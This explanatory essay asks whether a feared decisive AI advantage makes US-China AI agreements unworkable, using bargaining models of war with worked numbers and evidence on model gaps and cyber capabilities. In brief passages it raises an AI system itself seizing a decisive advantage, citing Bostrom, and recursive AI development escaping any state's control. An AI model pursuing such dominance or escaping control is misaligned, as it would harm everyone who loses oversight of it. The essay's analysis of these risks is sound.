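# Does the prospect of decisive AI advantage put international agreements out of reach?

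## What has to be judged, and the ideas needed to judge it

International agreements on artificial intelligence are promises between states about which AI systems they will build, how quickly, and how they will use them. Some are narrow, such as a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Others would halt all work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Most proposals centre on the United States and China because they lead the field.

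Suppose a government receives a draft of such an agreement. An adviser accepts its aims but recommends against signing, arguing that the deal cannot hold. In the adviser's view, whichever state first builds the most powerful AI will be too strong for anyone to punish if it walks away, and because every other party can foresee this, nobody has reason to rely on the text. On this reasoning, the only options are to race for the advantage or to stop the rival by force. The government has to decide whether the argument rules out the draft in front of it. The argument may rule out one draft but not another, because it rests on several premises about technology, danger and motive, and drafts differ in how much the parties must take on trust.

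Calls for agreements now come from inside the industry as well. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US policy institute. Two months later Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models, while repeating the worry that not building the technology may hand it to authoritarian powers. In November President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would do some "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

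### Decisive, large, and feared advantages

The adviser's argument depends on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which one state can secure its preferred outcomes against all others and which it can keep indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, uses nearly the same definition. Duration matters as much as strength, because a state that could win any war this year but expects others to catch up within five years still has to live with them afterwards. Below, "the leader" is the state that others expect to gain the advantage, and "the rival" is the state that fears it.

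The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In the book, the holder could be an AI system itself, which Bostrom expected to behave differently from a government. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he holds that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting such an advantage would not restrain an artificial system. One of them is caution, which makes people reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

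Ten years later, writers on US security policy applied the idea to states. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at growing speed) a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as a source for the doctrine that powerful AI yields dominance. In October 2024 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at most cognitive work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses all three statements, but adds that the dominant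 view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead over China. By September 2026 Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Winning here could mean anything from holding the larger share of the chip market to ruling the world.

The adviser's argument works only at the far end of that range. Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a military advantage to count as decisive. AI must bring a very fast or sudden leap in military capability, because if progress were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all the ability of a nuclear power to threaten retaliation. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, says that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence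 intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". A leader in that position could be richer, better armed and far ahead in science, but would still have to take into account the harm other states could do to it.

The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is a hard case because nobody can settle whether the United States could have used it to dominate the world. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that it could have, by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union reeled. Another replied that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a huge stretch of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The United States held back, and the Soviet Union tested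 its own bomb in 1949. A monopoly on the most destructive weapon in existence was therefore not enough by itself; the United States would have had to turn it into an unassailable position before it ended. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly suggests that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, and that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

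People disagree about whether AI could meet that standard. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the policy researcher Delaney thinks it more than 50% likely that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A commenter on the essay who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%. Patell and Guest lean towards doubt, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

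A rival, however, acts on what it believes. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that a state which thinks another is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover would gain a lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would then not fear a real advantage, and preventive war would be less likely for a while.

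Governments therefore decide whether to sign an agreement based on what they believe about the advantage, but whether the leader later complies depends on the power it actually has. A rival's fear also comes in degrees. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get it, and that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival. As an illustration, if a rival gives even odds to the first, to the second if the first holds, and to the third if both hold, it puts the chance of disaster at one in eight. That is alarming but far from certainty, and such a rival might need only moderate reassurance to hold back from an attack.

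### Promises without a court

The other half of the adviser's case is about promises, and an everyday example shows how it works. A baker rents a shop on a lease with one year left. A large brick oven would double the baker's trade, and the landlord could share in the gain through a somewhat higher rent, so both want it built. But the oven can't be moved. At the next renewal, the landlord could demand nearly all of the extra profit, and the baker would pay rather than abandon the oven. The landlord promises not to do this, and may even mean it. But the baker can see that the landlord will have reason to break the promise in a year, and so doesn't build the oven. Both end up with less money than if the baker had built it.

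This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. More information would not help, because the baker already fully understands the landlord's position. It would help if the baker's only doubt were whether the floor would bear the weight, since a surveyor could check that.

Both kinds of trouble can lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off than a costly war. He used a simple bargaining model to reach two main answers. Leaders may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the terms. Powell (2006) adds that a commitment problem can contribute to a conflict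 alongside missing information or be the main cause by itself.

The two call for different remedies in an AI agreement. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, as Delaney notes, but not which algorithms run inside it. Inspectors could find out some of what satellites miss, but they could not give the leader a reason to keep its word after it had grown strong. Delaney also concedes that a rival that learned more about the leader's progress might only become more worried.

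The problem comes from a power shift, a change over time in what each side could win by force. Fearon argues that a rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its rival concessions both now and later. The rival can keep the concessions it receives now, but it cannot make the rising state deliver the rest once that state is stronger. This makes preventive war tempting, more than the growth in power itself does.

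The baker and the landlord can solve their problem easily by signing a ten-year lease at a fixed rent, which a court will enforce. States lack this remedy because no authority can police agreements between them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. The International Court of Justice hears only states that consent to its jurisdiction, and enforcement of its judgments depends on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. States rely instead on other penalties. A government that breaks a treaty risks isolation, worse terms of trade and fewer military partners, which gives others some reason to trust it to keep its word.

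Fearon points out that the absence of a world government is not enough to explain why bargaining fails. The adviser therefore has to show that the advantage would also remove the substitutes for one. Delaney claims that it would, because by definition other states can no longer meaningfully constrain a state that has a decisive strategic advantage, whatever it signed beforehand.

### What the parties promise, and how much they settle

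The objection that a state will break its word is incomplete unless it specifies the promise. A state could promise not to acquire a decisive advantage, by not building the systems that would provide it, or, if it already holds the advantage, promise not to exploit it against others. Patell and Guest study the promise not to exploit, which they call restraint, and expressly set aside proposals to avoid building such systems or to preserve a balance between countries. They find that it is hard to make the promise believable if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain the new capabilities, but more feasible if adversaries have realistic doubts about US capabilities and intentions.

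The two promises differ in when a state would break them. A state breaks a promise not to exploit an advantage after it has become dominant, when others can do little about it. It breaks a promise not to acquire one by starting to build, while sanctions, a competing programme or sabotage can still hurt it. The baker's equivalent of a promise not to acquire is an oven on wheels. The landlord never gains a hold over him, so the landlord's future greed matters much less. An argument that no dominant state would honour its pledges therefore does little to show that a promise not to acquire would fail.

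A party could break that promise in secret. The promise is therefore only as good as its verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, and verification has to detect a violation early enough for a response to work. The agreement also has to settle where each party stands when building stops. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place.

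Some proposals fall between the two promises. Patell and Guest describe "foreclosure guarantees", under which the leader would build powerful AI that cannot, or will not, help to subjugate other countries. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and the rival would need proof that the leader had no hidden system without the safeguard.

Agreements also differ in scope. A full bargain decides who may build the most powerful AI and how its owners may use its power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a severe version, in which the United States and China would lead a halt to superintelligence, with global enforcement and verification, until the critical problems of aligning AI with human values are solved. Since nobody could build superintelligence during the halt, the agreement would not need to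 decide how it may be used.

A partial agreement covers one risk, activity or procedure and leaves the wider competition unsettled. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a nuclear hotline after the Cuban missile crisis while their arms race continued. For AI, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the U.S. and Chinese governments to trust each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, expected no treaty between them but still urged them to share their concerns about losing control of AI models. The adviser's argument applies much less to such agreements, provided that keeping them does not expose either side to domination by the other.

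Hendrycks and Khoja state the pessimistic view most bluntly: "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Delaney shares much of their reasoning but looks for ways to make promises binding. Katzke and Futerman dispute the pessimistic view because they see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. Patell and Guest think that even a promise not to exploit could reassure a rival that is unsure what it faces.

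### The questions in order

A government can test the adviser's case against a given draft by asking six questions.

1. Is the logic valid? If every premise were true, would all agreements fail, or only those that rely on a promise not to exploit?
2. Would a lead convert into dominance? Conversion is the step from better AI to military, economic or political dominance, and without it the leader remains open to punishment.
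3. How much catastrophic risk do the rivals share? A leader that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason to keep a deal even if nobody can punish it.
4. What would the leader lose by breaking its word? The answer depends on what other states, its own institutions and its own technology could still deny it.
5. What do racing and prevention offer instead? Preventive action means sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes stronger, and a shaky agreement may still be better than that, or than a race.
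6. Is a smaller deal available? If the full bargain fails, some part of it may ask so little trust of either side that both would keep it anyway.

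## Testing the pessimistic argument with a simple calculation

Set out in steps, the adviser's case against signing looks like this:

1. If one state alone builds sufficiently advanced AI, it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Once it has the advantage, it gains more by using it against other states than by keeping a promise not to.
3. Its rivals foresee this.
4. No outside power can make it keep the promise.
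5. Its rivals therefore race for the advantage themselves, or use force to stop the leader from getting it.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises. A government can check by logic whether step 5 follows from them, and for which kinds of agreement, before it takes any view on the technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a version of every step. They think a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and that this speed matters more than any particular weapon. Such a state might even get around nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route to this advantage is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. They also think Russia would not be reassured by an American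 promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. They conclude that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and have no cooperative measures in place, and they propose managing it through threats of sabotage.

Delaney reaches a similar conclusion by applying Fearon's theory of war to AI. The leader could outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons, or disable the forces that a nuclear state keeps for retaliation. But Delaney traces the problem more exactly to the lack of a guarantee that the leader would share the new wealth and not trample its rivals. With that guarantee, rivals could accept another country's superintelligence, and they would much prefer this to the risk of a nuclear war.

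### Why a costly war needs explaining

Fearon's puzzle about why states fight destructive wars also applies when a state faces domination. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 10, and a war would destroy 2 of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 8, so each expects 4 from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 4, such as 5 and 5 or 5.9 and 4.1. Such divisions exist under very broad conditions, even when one side is much stronger. So an explanation of a war has to include what stopped the two sides from agreeing on a division, or from relying on it, and not just a government's belief that the war was worth the losses.

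The fact that only one state can dominate the world doesn't strengthen the adviser's argument. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were a possible but weak explanation for war, since states can usually add side payments or take turns. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation at all. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses from fighting. The obstacle is that the loser can ignore the result, which is again a commitment problem.

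States keep many promises that no court enforces, often because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show when that expectation isn't enough. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate. Likewise, a state that gained a decisive advantage by cheating once would leave its rival unable to retaliate.

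Most power shifts are less extreme. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 saw Russian military power growing and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up their ally Austria-Hungary. There was little point in proposing that Russia promise restraint, because everyone knew that a stronger Russia could push further with little resistance. Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the war by itself. Germany's leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia, and their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't. This is a more modest claim than the adviser's claim that rivals must race or attack.

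### The most a leader can credibly offer

Powell turned this reasoning into a condition that readers can check with simple arithmetic. In every period, two states share a benefit worth 1, which stands for everything they dispute, such as territory, trade and influence. Both value a benefit that arrives one period from now at δ times the same benefit today, where δ (the discount factor) is just below 1. Either state can start a war, which destroys part of the benefit for good and gives the winner all the rest. The leader will be stronger in the next period than it is now.

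To avoid an attack today, the leader has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival would get by fighting. The offer has two parts:

- In the current period, the leader can hand over the whole benefit, which is worth 1.
- From the next period on, the whole future is worth V. By then the leader will be able to take L by force, so it will never settle for less than L, and the rival will not believe any promise that would leave it with less. At most, then, the leader can promise V − L. Since the rival has to wait a period for this, it is worth δ(V − L) today.

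The best offer that the rival can believe is the sum of the two. If F is the value to the rival of fighting now, the rival acts when

F > 1 + δ(V − L)

Nobody in this story is misinformed or unusually greedy. Both states know all the numbers, and both would rather avoid the war.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9. A benefit of 1 in every period is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to V = 10. If war destroys 20% of that value, leaving 8, and each side has an even chance of winning today, the rival expects F = 4 from fighting now.

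Now suppose that the leader's chance of winning will rise to 75% in the next period. It could then expect to get L = 6 by fighting (75% of 8). It can credibly offer the rival 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6, for example by giving up all of today's benefit and 40% of the benefit in every later period. A deal exists because 4.6 is more than the 4 the rival can expect from fighting now. The agreement holds without anyone enforcing it, even though the leader becomes much stronger, because the leader still does no better by fighting than by keeping to the terms.

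If the advantage is decisive and the leader loses nothing by using it, the leader can take everything, so L = 10. The most it can offer the rival is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, because any promise about later periods is worthless. The rival prefers to fight, since war gives each side an expected 4. That is less than the 5 each would have got from a permanent even split.

Between these two cases the offer shrinks steadily:

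| Leader's position in the next period | What it can take by force (L) | Most it can credibly offer now | Result, if the rival gets 4 by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of winning | 6 | 4.6 | Deal possible |
| 83% chance of winning | 6.7 | 4 | Break-even |
| 90% chance of winning | 7.2 | 3.5 | Deal fails |
| Certain to win, but war still destroys 20% | 8 | 2.8 | Deal fails |
| Decisive advantage, costless to use | 10 | 1 | Deal fails |

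The break-even point should worry people who favour agreements, because the deal already fails when the leader has a 90% chance of winning an ordinary, costly war, which is well short of a decisive advantage. Arguing that AI will never bring complete and permanent dominance is therefore not enough to answer the adviser, since a large enough increase in ordinary military strength would also make the promise fail.

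### Sudden and gradual shifts

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift within one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting, which in the example is 2 out of 10. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to certainty by five percentage points per period, instead of all at once, and the other figures stay the same, the condition for war is never met. The leader can keep the peace by giving its rival 76% of the benefit in the first period, 72% in the second, and so on down to 40% in the tenth, then nothing. At the start, these shares are worth exactly 4 to the rival, as much as going to war.

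When the shift is gradual, the leader ends up just as strong as it would after a sudden leap, but without a war on the way. Even a decisive advantage could arrive peacefully like this. However, the calculation assumes that a gain now can make up for a loss later, and few governments would trade their country's independence for ten good years. The gradual case is therefore more reassuring about shifts that leave the weaker side alive and sovereign.

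Whether power shifts too fast for a deal to hold depends on how long a period lasts. A period is most naturally read as the time a state needs to notice a change and respond. If that takes three months, a rise in power over five years is gradual, while one over six weeks is sudden. Powell's condition becomes somewhat stricter for very patient states, with δ close to 1. If war destroys 20%, the deal fails when the leader's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points in a single period, compared with 33 points in the baseline.

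The baseline also assumes that both sides know who will lead. In a close race either might lead, and Powell shows that this can cause the same problem. A state that waits gives its opponent the chance to move first, so waiting shifts power. When war destroys 20%, no peaceful division is stable if moving first rather than second changes a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If the first state to finish won outright, the change would be far larger than that. Fearon doubts that real first-move advantages are so extreme. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more often reduce the number of stable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

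### Which promises fail

The calculation does show that the adviser is right about one kind of promise. If a state is sure to gain a decisive advantage and would lose nothing by using it, its bare pledge not to do so gives others no assurance. A sincere pledge is little better. Patell and Guest point out that intentions can change after the signing, because new people take office or because power changes those who hold it. The far better lie detection that Delaney hopes AI could bring might show whether leaders mean to honour the treaties they sign, but it would not reveal what their successors will want.

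Gestures of goodwill that require a sacrifice face a similar difficulty. Patell and Guest adapt the models of Fearon and Powell to a leader whose rival doesn't know whether it is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, since it is waiting for the chance to dominate. It will therefore make any sacrifice a restrained leader would make to look harmless, so the rival can't use the sacrifice to tell which kind of leader it faces. A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word can work, but it must be at least as large as the gain from domination.

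A promise not to acquire the advantage changes the calculation, because a leader that doesn't build the system can take only 4 by force in the next period, as it can today. The most it can credibly offer is then 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 6.4, well above the 5 that each side would get from an even split. Fearon noted that a rising state may do well to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since that can save it from an attack while it is weak. For this reason, states that gained territory under the old European balance of power sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

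The leader could sign the agreement and then build in secret. Suppose that it gets everything, worth 10, if it finishes before the rival can respond. If the rival finds out in time, the two fight on even terms and the leader expects 4. Keeping the agreement is worth 5. A leader that cheats still receives its half of the benefit until the project succeeds or is discovered, so only these three values matter. If the project's chance of success is q, the leader expects to do better by cheating when 10q + 4(1 − q) > 5, which means q is greater than 1/6.

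One in six is a demanding standard, since inspectors who missed one in five secret projects would not meet it. A harsher response helps. If the leader could expect a payoff of only 2 after getting caught, cheating would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above three in eight. These figures are as illustrative as the others, but they show that a promise not to acquire a decisive advantage fails if the leader has a good enough chance of finishing before others can respond. If that chance is lower, the promise can hold even between states that distrust each other completely.

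People disagree about how much time a rival would have. David Abecassis, a critic of the sabotage strategy, thinks intelligence recursion could run its course within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They use this to defend their own strategy, but it supports an agreement just as much, because other states can punish a violation that takes months. Hendrycks and Khoja are pessimistic about promises that can't be enforced. They expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless there is a robust way to detect and stop violations, and they describe transparency and verification as the scaffolding for enforceable agreements.

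### Racing does not follow from the arithmetic

In step 5, the rival's alternatives to trust are racing and force, but the calculation supports only force. In both Fearon's and Powell's models, the threatened state can accept an offer or fight, but it can't try to catch up. To conclude that a worthless promise leads to a race, the adviser must also assume that the rival has a fair chance of catching up, and that trying is worth more than either a war or a safer agreement. Some states could not meet those conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

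A long race can itself give states a reason to fight. In a separate model, Powell includes what states spend on arms to deter each other, which most theories of war leave out. If this spending goes on long enough, a state may prefer to end it by fighting one war, even though deterrence works and nobody's power is shifting. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if states are very patient and war would destroy 20% of their resources, at least one side wants to fight when the two together spend more than 20% of those resources on arms. An agreement that cuts the cost of competing therefore removes a reason for war, even if it doesn't change the balance of power.

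Fighting may also be no better for the rival than accepting a promise it can't trust. In the baseline, the rival fights because war would destroy only 20% of what is at stake. If war destroyed 80%, the rival could expect just 1 from fighting, no more than a leader with a decisive advantage could credibly offer. The rival would then gain nothing by attacking, though it would still have no reason to believe the promise. For open war between nuclear powers, 80% may be the more realistic figure. Sabotage would destroy less, but might also achieve less.

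### What the baseline leaves out

In the baseline, both states know exactly how strong the leader will become. Suppose instead that the rival thinks the leader might gain a decisive advantage, and otherwise expects the two to stay level. With the same figures, a deal is possible as long as the rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage below about 44%. Delaney's estimate, that a state which alone built superintelligence would more likely than not gain the advantage, is too high for a deal. At exactly 50%, the leader could offer only 3.7. The commenter's estimate of below 10% would allow a deal, since the leader could then offer at least 5.9. Fearon, whose theory the adviser relies on, doubts the first premise, since he is sceptical in Perry World House's collection that AI will free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

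Better information can raise or lower the estimate. Powell describes how Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became increasingly confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it chose to fight. In the AI example, a rival that raised its estimate from 30% to 60% after an inspection would go from accepting a deal to rejecting it.

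The baseline also assumes that the leader can take everything without losses. But governing hostile countries costs money, and the leader may still face some of the usual penalties for breaking a treaty. If these losses came to a third of everything at stake, L would fall from 10 to the break-even point of 6.7, and even an overwhelmingly strong leader could make a believable offer. It is unclear whether real losses would come close to a third. Patell and Guest expect some damage to the leader's reputation, but probably not enough by itself to make a promise credible.

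The calculation also leaves out any harm the technology might do to the state that builds it, so the leader's new power is pure gain. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe this, since they think that recursion could also end with no state in control of the result. A leader that took this danger seriously would subtract the possible harm from the 10 it hopes to win by cheating, and might then find it in its own interest to keep a promise not to acquire the technology.

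Finally, the calculation includes only two states and treats each as one person. Powell shows that this can hide a cause of war. A government that expects victory to keep it in office may fight even if the country as a whole would do better to settle, because the governing faction prefers a large share of a smaller total. Fearon also sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer its harms, though he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. AI adds a further complication because private companies build the strongest American systems. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A pledge that binds the US government but leaves the companies free to build might therefore do little to reassure Beijing.

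## Judging whether an AI lead would become dominance

The calculation has so far taken the adviser's first premise as given: a state that alone builds sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. To get from better AI to that position, the leader has to succeed at five steps:

1. It has better models than anyone else.
2. It stays ahead long enough to use them.
3. The models give it new weapons, or much faster industrial growth.
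4. It builds and fields the results at scale.
5. It escapes nuclear retaliation.

An assessor who thinks each step is 85% likely, once the earlier ones have succeeded, should put the chance of all five at only 44%. This calculation is a useful check on confident forecasts, but it can make dominance look too unlikely. Models good enough to design new weapons would probably help to run the factories too, and people who estimate the steps one at a time tend to forget such connections. A leader might also reach dominance by another route, such as crippling its rivals with cyberattacks without ever outproducing them.

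### The size of the lead

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) assumed that the best American models were about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI found the same average in data from 2023 to December 2025, over which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Finke's figure probably comes from Epoch, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

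Later comparisons disagree. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best publicly available proprietary models. The leading open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the same score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

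When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was only 64 days. It grew over the following month even though Kimi didn't get worse, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. Any single reading therefore depends partly on when it is taken.

The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks whose questions are secret, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can read. Gaps expressed as percentages are even harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, gives a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models. A difference that small could have no practical effect, or it could separate a model that finishes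 a long task from one that fails near the end.

The gap ranges from two months to eight or more, depending on the test and the date. These figures all leave out unreleased models, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Whether the lead would last

How much weaker a follower is depends on both its lag in months and how fast the technology is moving. AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). At that pace, a follower three months behind has 77% of the leader's performance, and one seven months behind has 55%. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to, say, one month, a follower three months behind would have only an eighth of the leader's performance.

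This is the best argument for taking a small lead seriously. It may matter soon, since recent forecasts put powerful AI closer than people had thought (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*).

In the example, however, the follower still reaches the leader's present level three months later. Compounding widens the gap in ability without lengthening that delay. If progress slows, the follower closes most of the gap within months. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use those three months to stop the follower from taking the same path, for example by wrecking its data centres. Whether the advantage is decisive therefore depends on how much the leader can do in a short period of great superiority.

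The lag could also change. Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, the present gap makes them look more independent than they are. If an American company then kept its best model private, they could not distill it, and the company's lead might grow from a few months to much more.

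Espionage erodes a lead, since a thief who copies a model's weights closes the gap in a day. Mueller, a contributor to Perry World House's collection, thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Private investment, however, favours a lasting American lead. In the year that the AI Index covers, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

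### From better models to usable power

Mueller sorts the capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four groups: unstoppable attacks, impenetrable defences, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

The clearest measurements concern cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in July, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). According to The Decoder, this fits UK AISI's earlier estimate that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If so, a few months of progress were enough to more than double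 a model's score.

A leader could exploit such a gap only until others closed it, and the gap has been shrinking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes UK AISI's finding that the lag in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025. On a more recent set of 70 narrow tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, though the lag was somewhat longer on extended exercises. Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the new model at 55 for general ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), but that score doesn't show that it had caught up in hacking.

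Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in hacking, but doubts that this could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet its attacks never disabled Ukrainian society. Weisiger also argues that AGI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. That is probably too strong as a general rule. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an air-gapped Iranian plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. An air gap still slows an attacker and usually forces it to involve a person, which matters a great deal if the leader has only a few months to act.

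Weisiger considers whether AGI would win battles through better decisions or faster ones. Better decisions have limits because opponents make themselves unpredictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a clever deception, but if the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan would still be a gamble. Speed could help more, for instance with swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even nets, and firepower is so intense that no system survives for long. An army with AGI would have to keep replacing its machines, so factory output would limit what it could do.

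Fearon, in the same Perry World House collection, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers on land, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. But he thinks a state might gain greatly in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and surveillance. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. A sceptic about nuclear dominance can therefore still accept that AI could decide a regional war, such as one over Taiwan.

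Fearon and Weisiger both expect little from political manipulation using AI. Fearon calls it fanciful that AI could persuade a large majority of people of whatever its owner wanted, and thinks greater distrust and division are more likely. Weisiger adds that people who suspect a message is AI propaganda may resist its sender more stubbornly.

### Building at scale

New weapons need factories, parts, trained crews and tactics. Fearon argues that each of these involves thousands of decisions by people with different interests and information, and that no amount of intelligence would remove their disagreements. Mueller assumed in 2025 that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. They may need less time than that, particularly if AI systems run whole companies or factories and fewer people have to agree.

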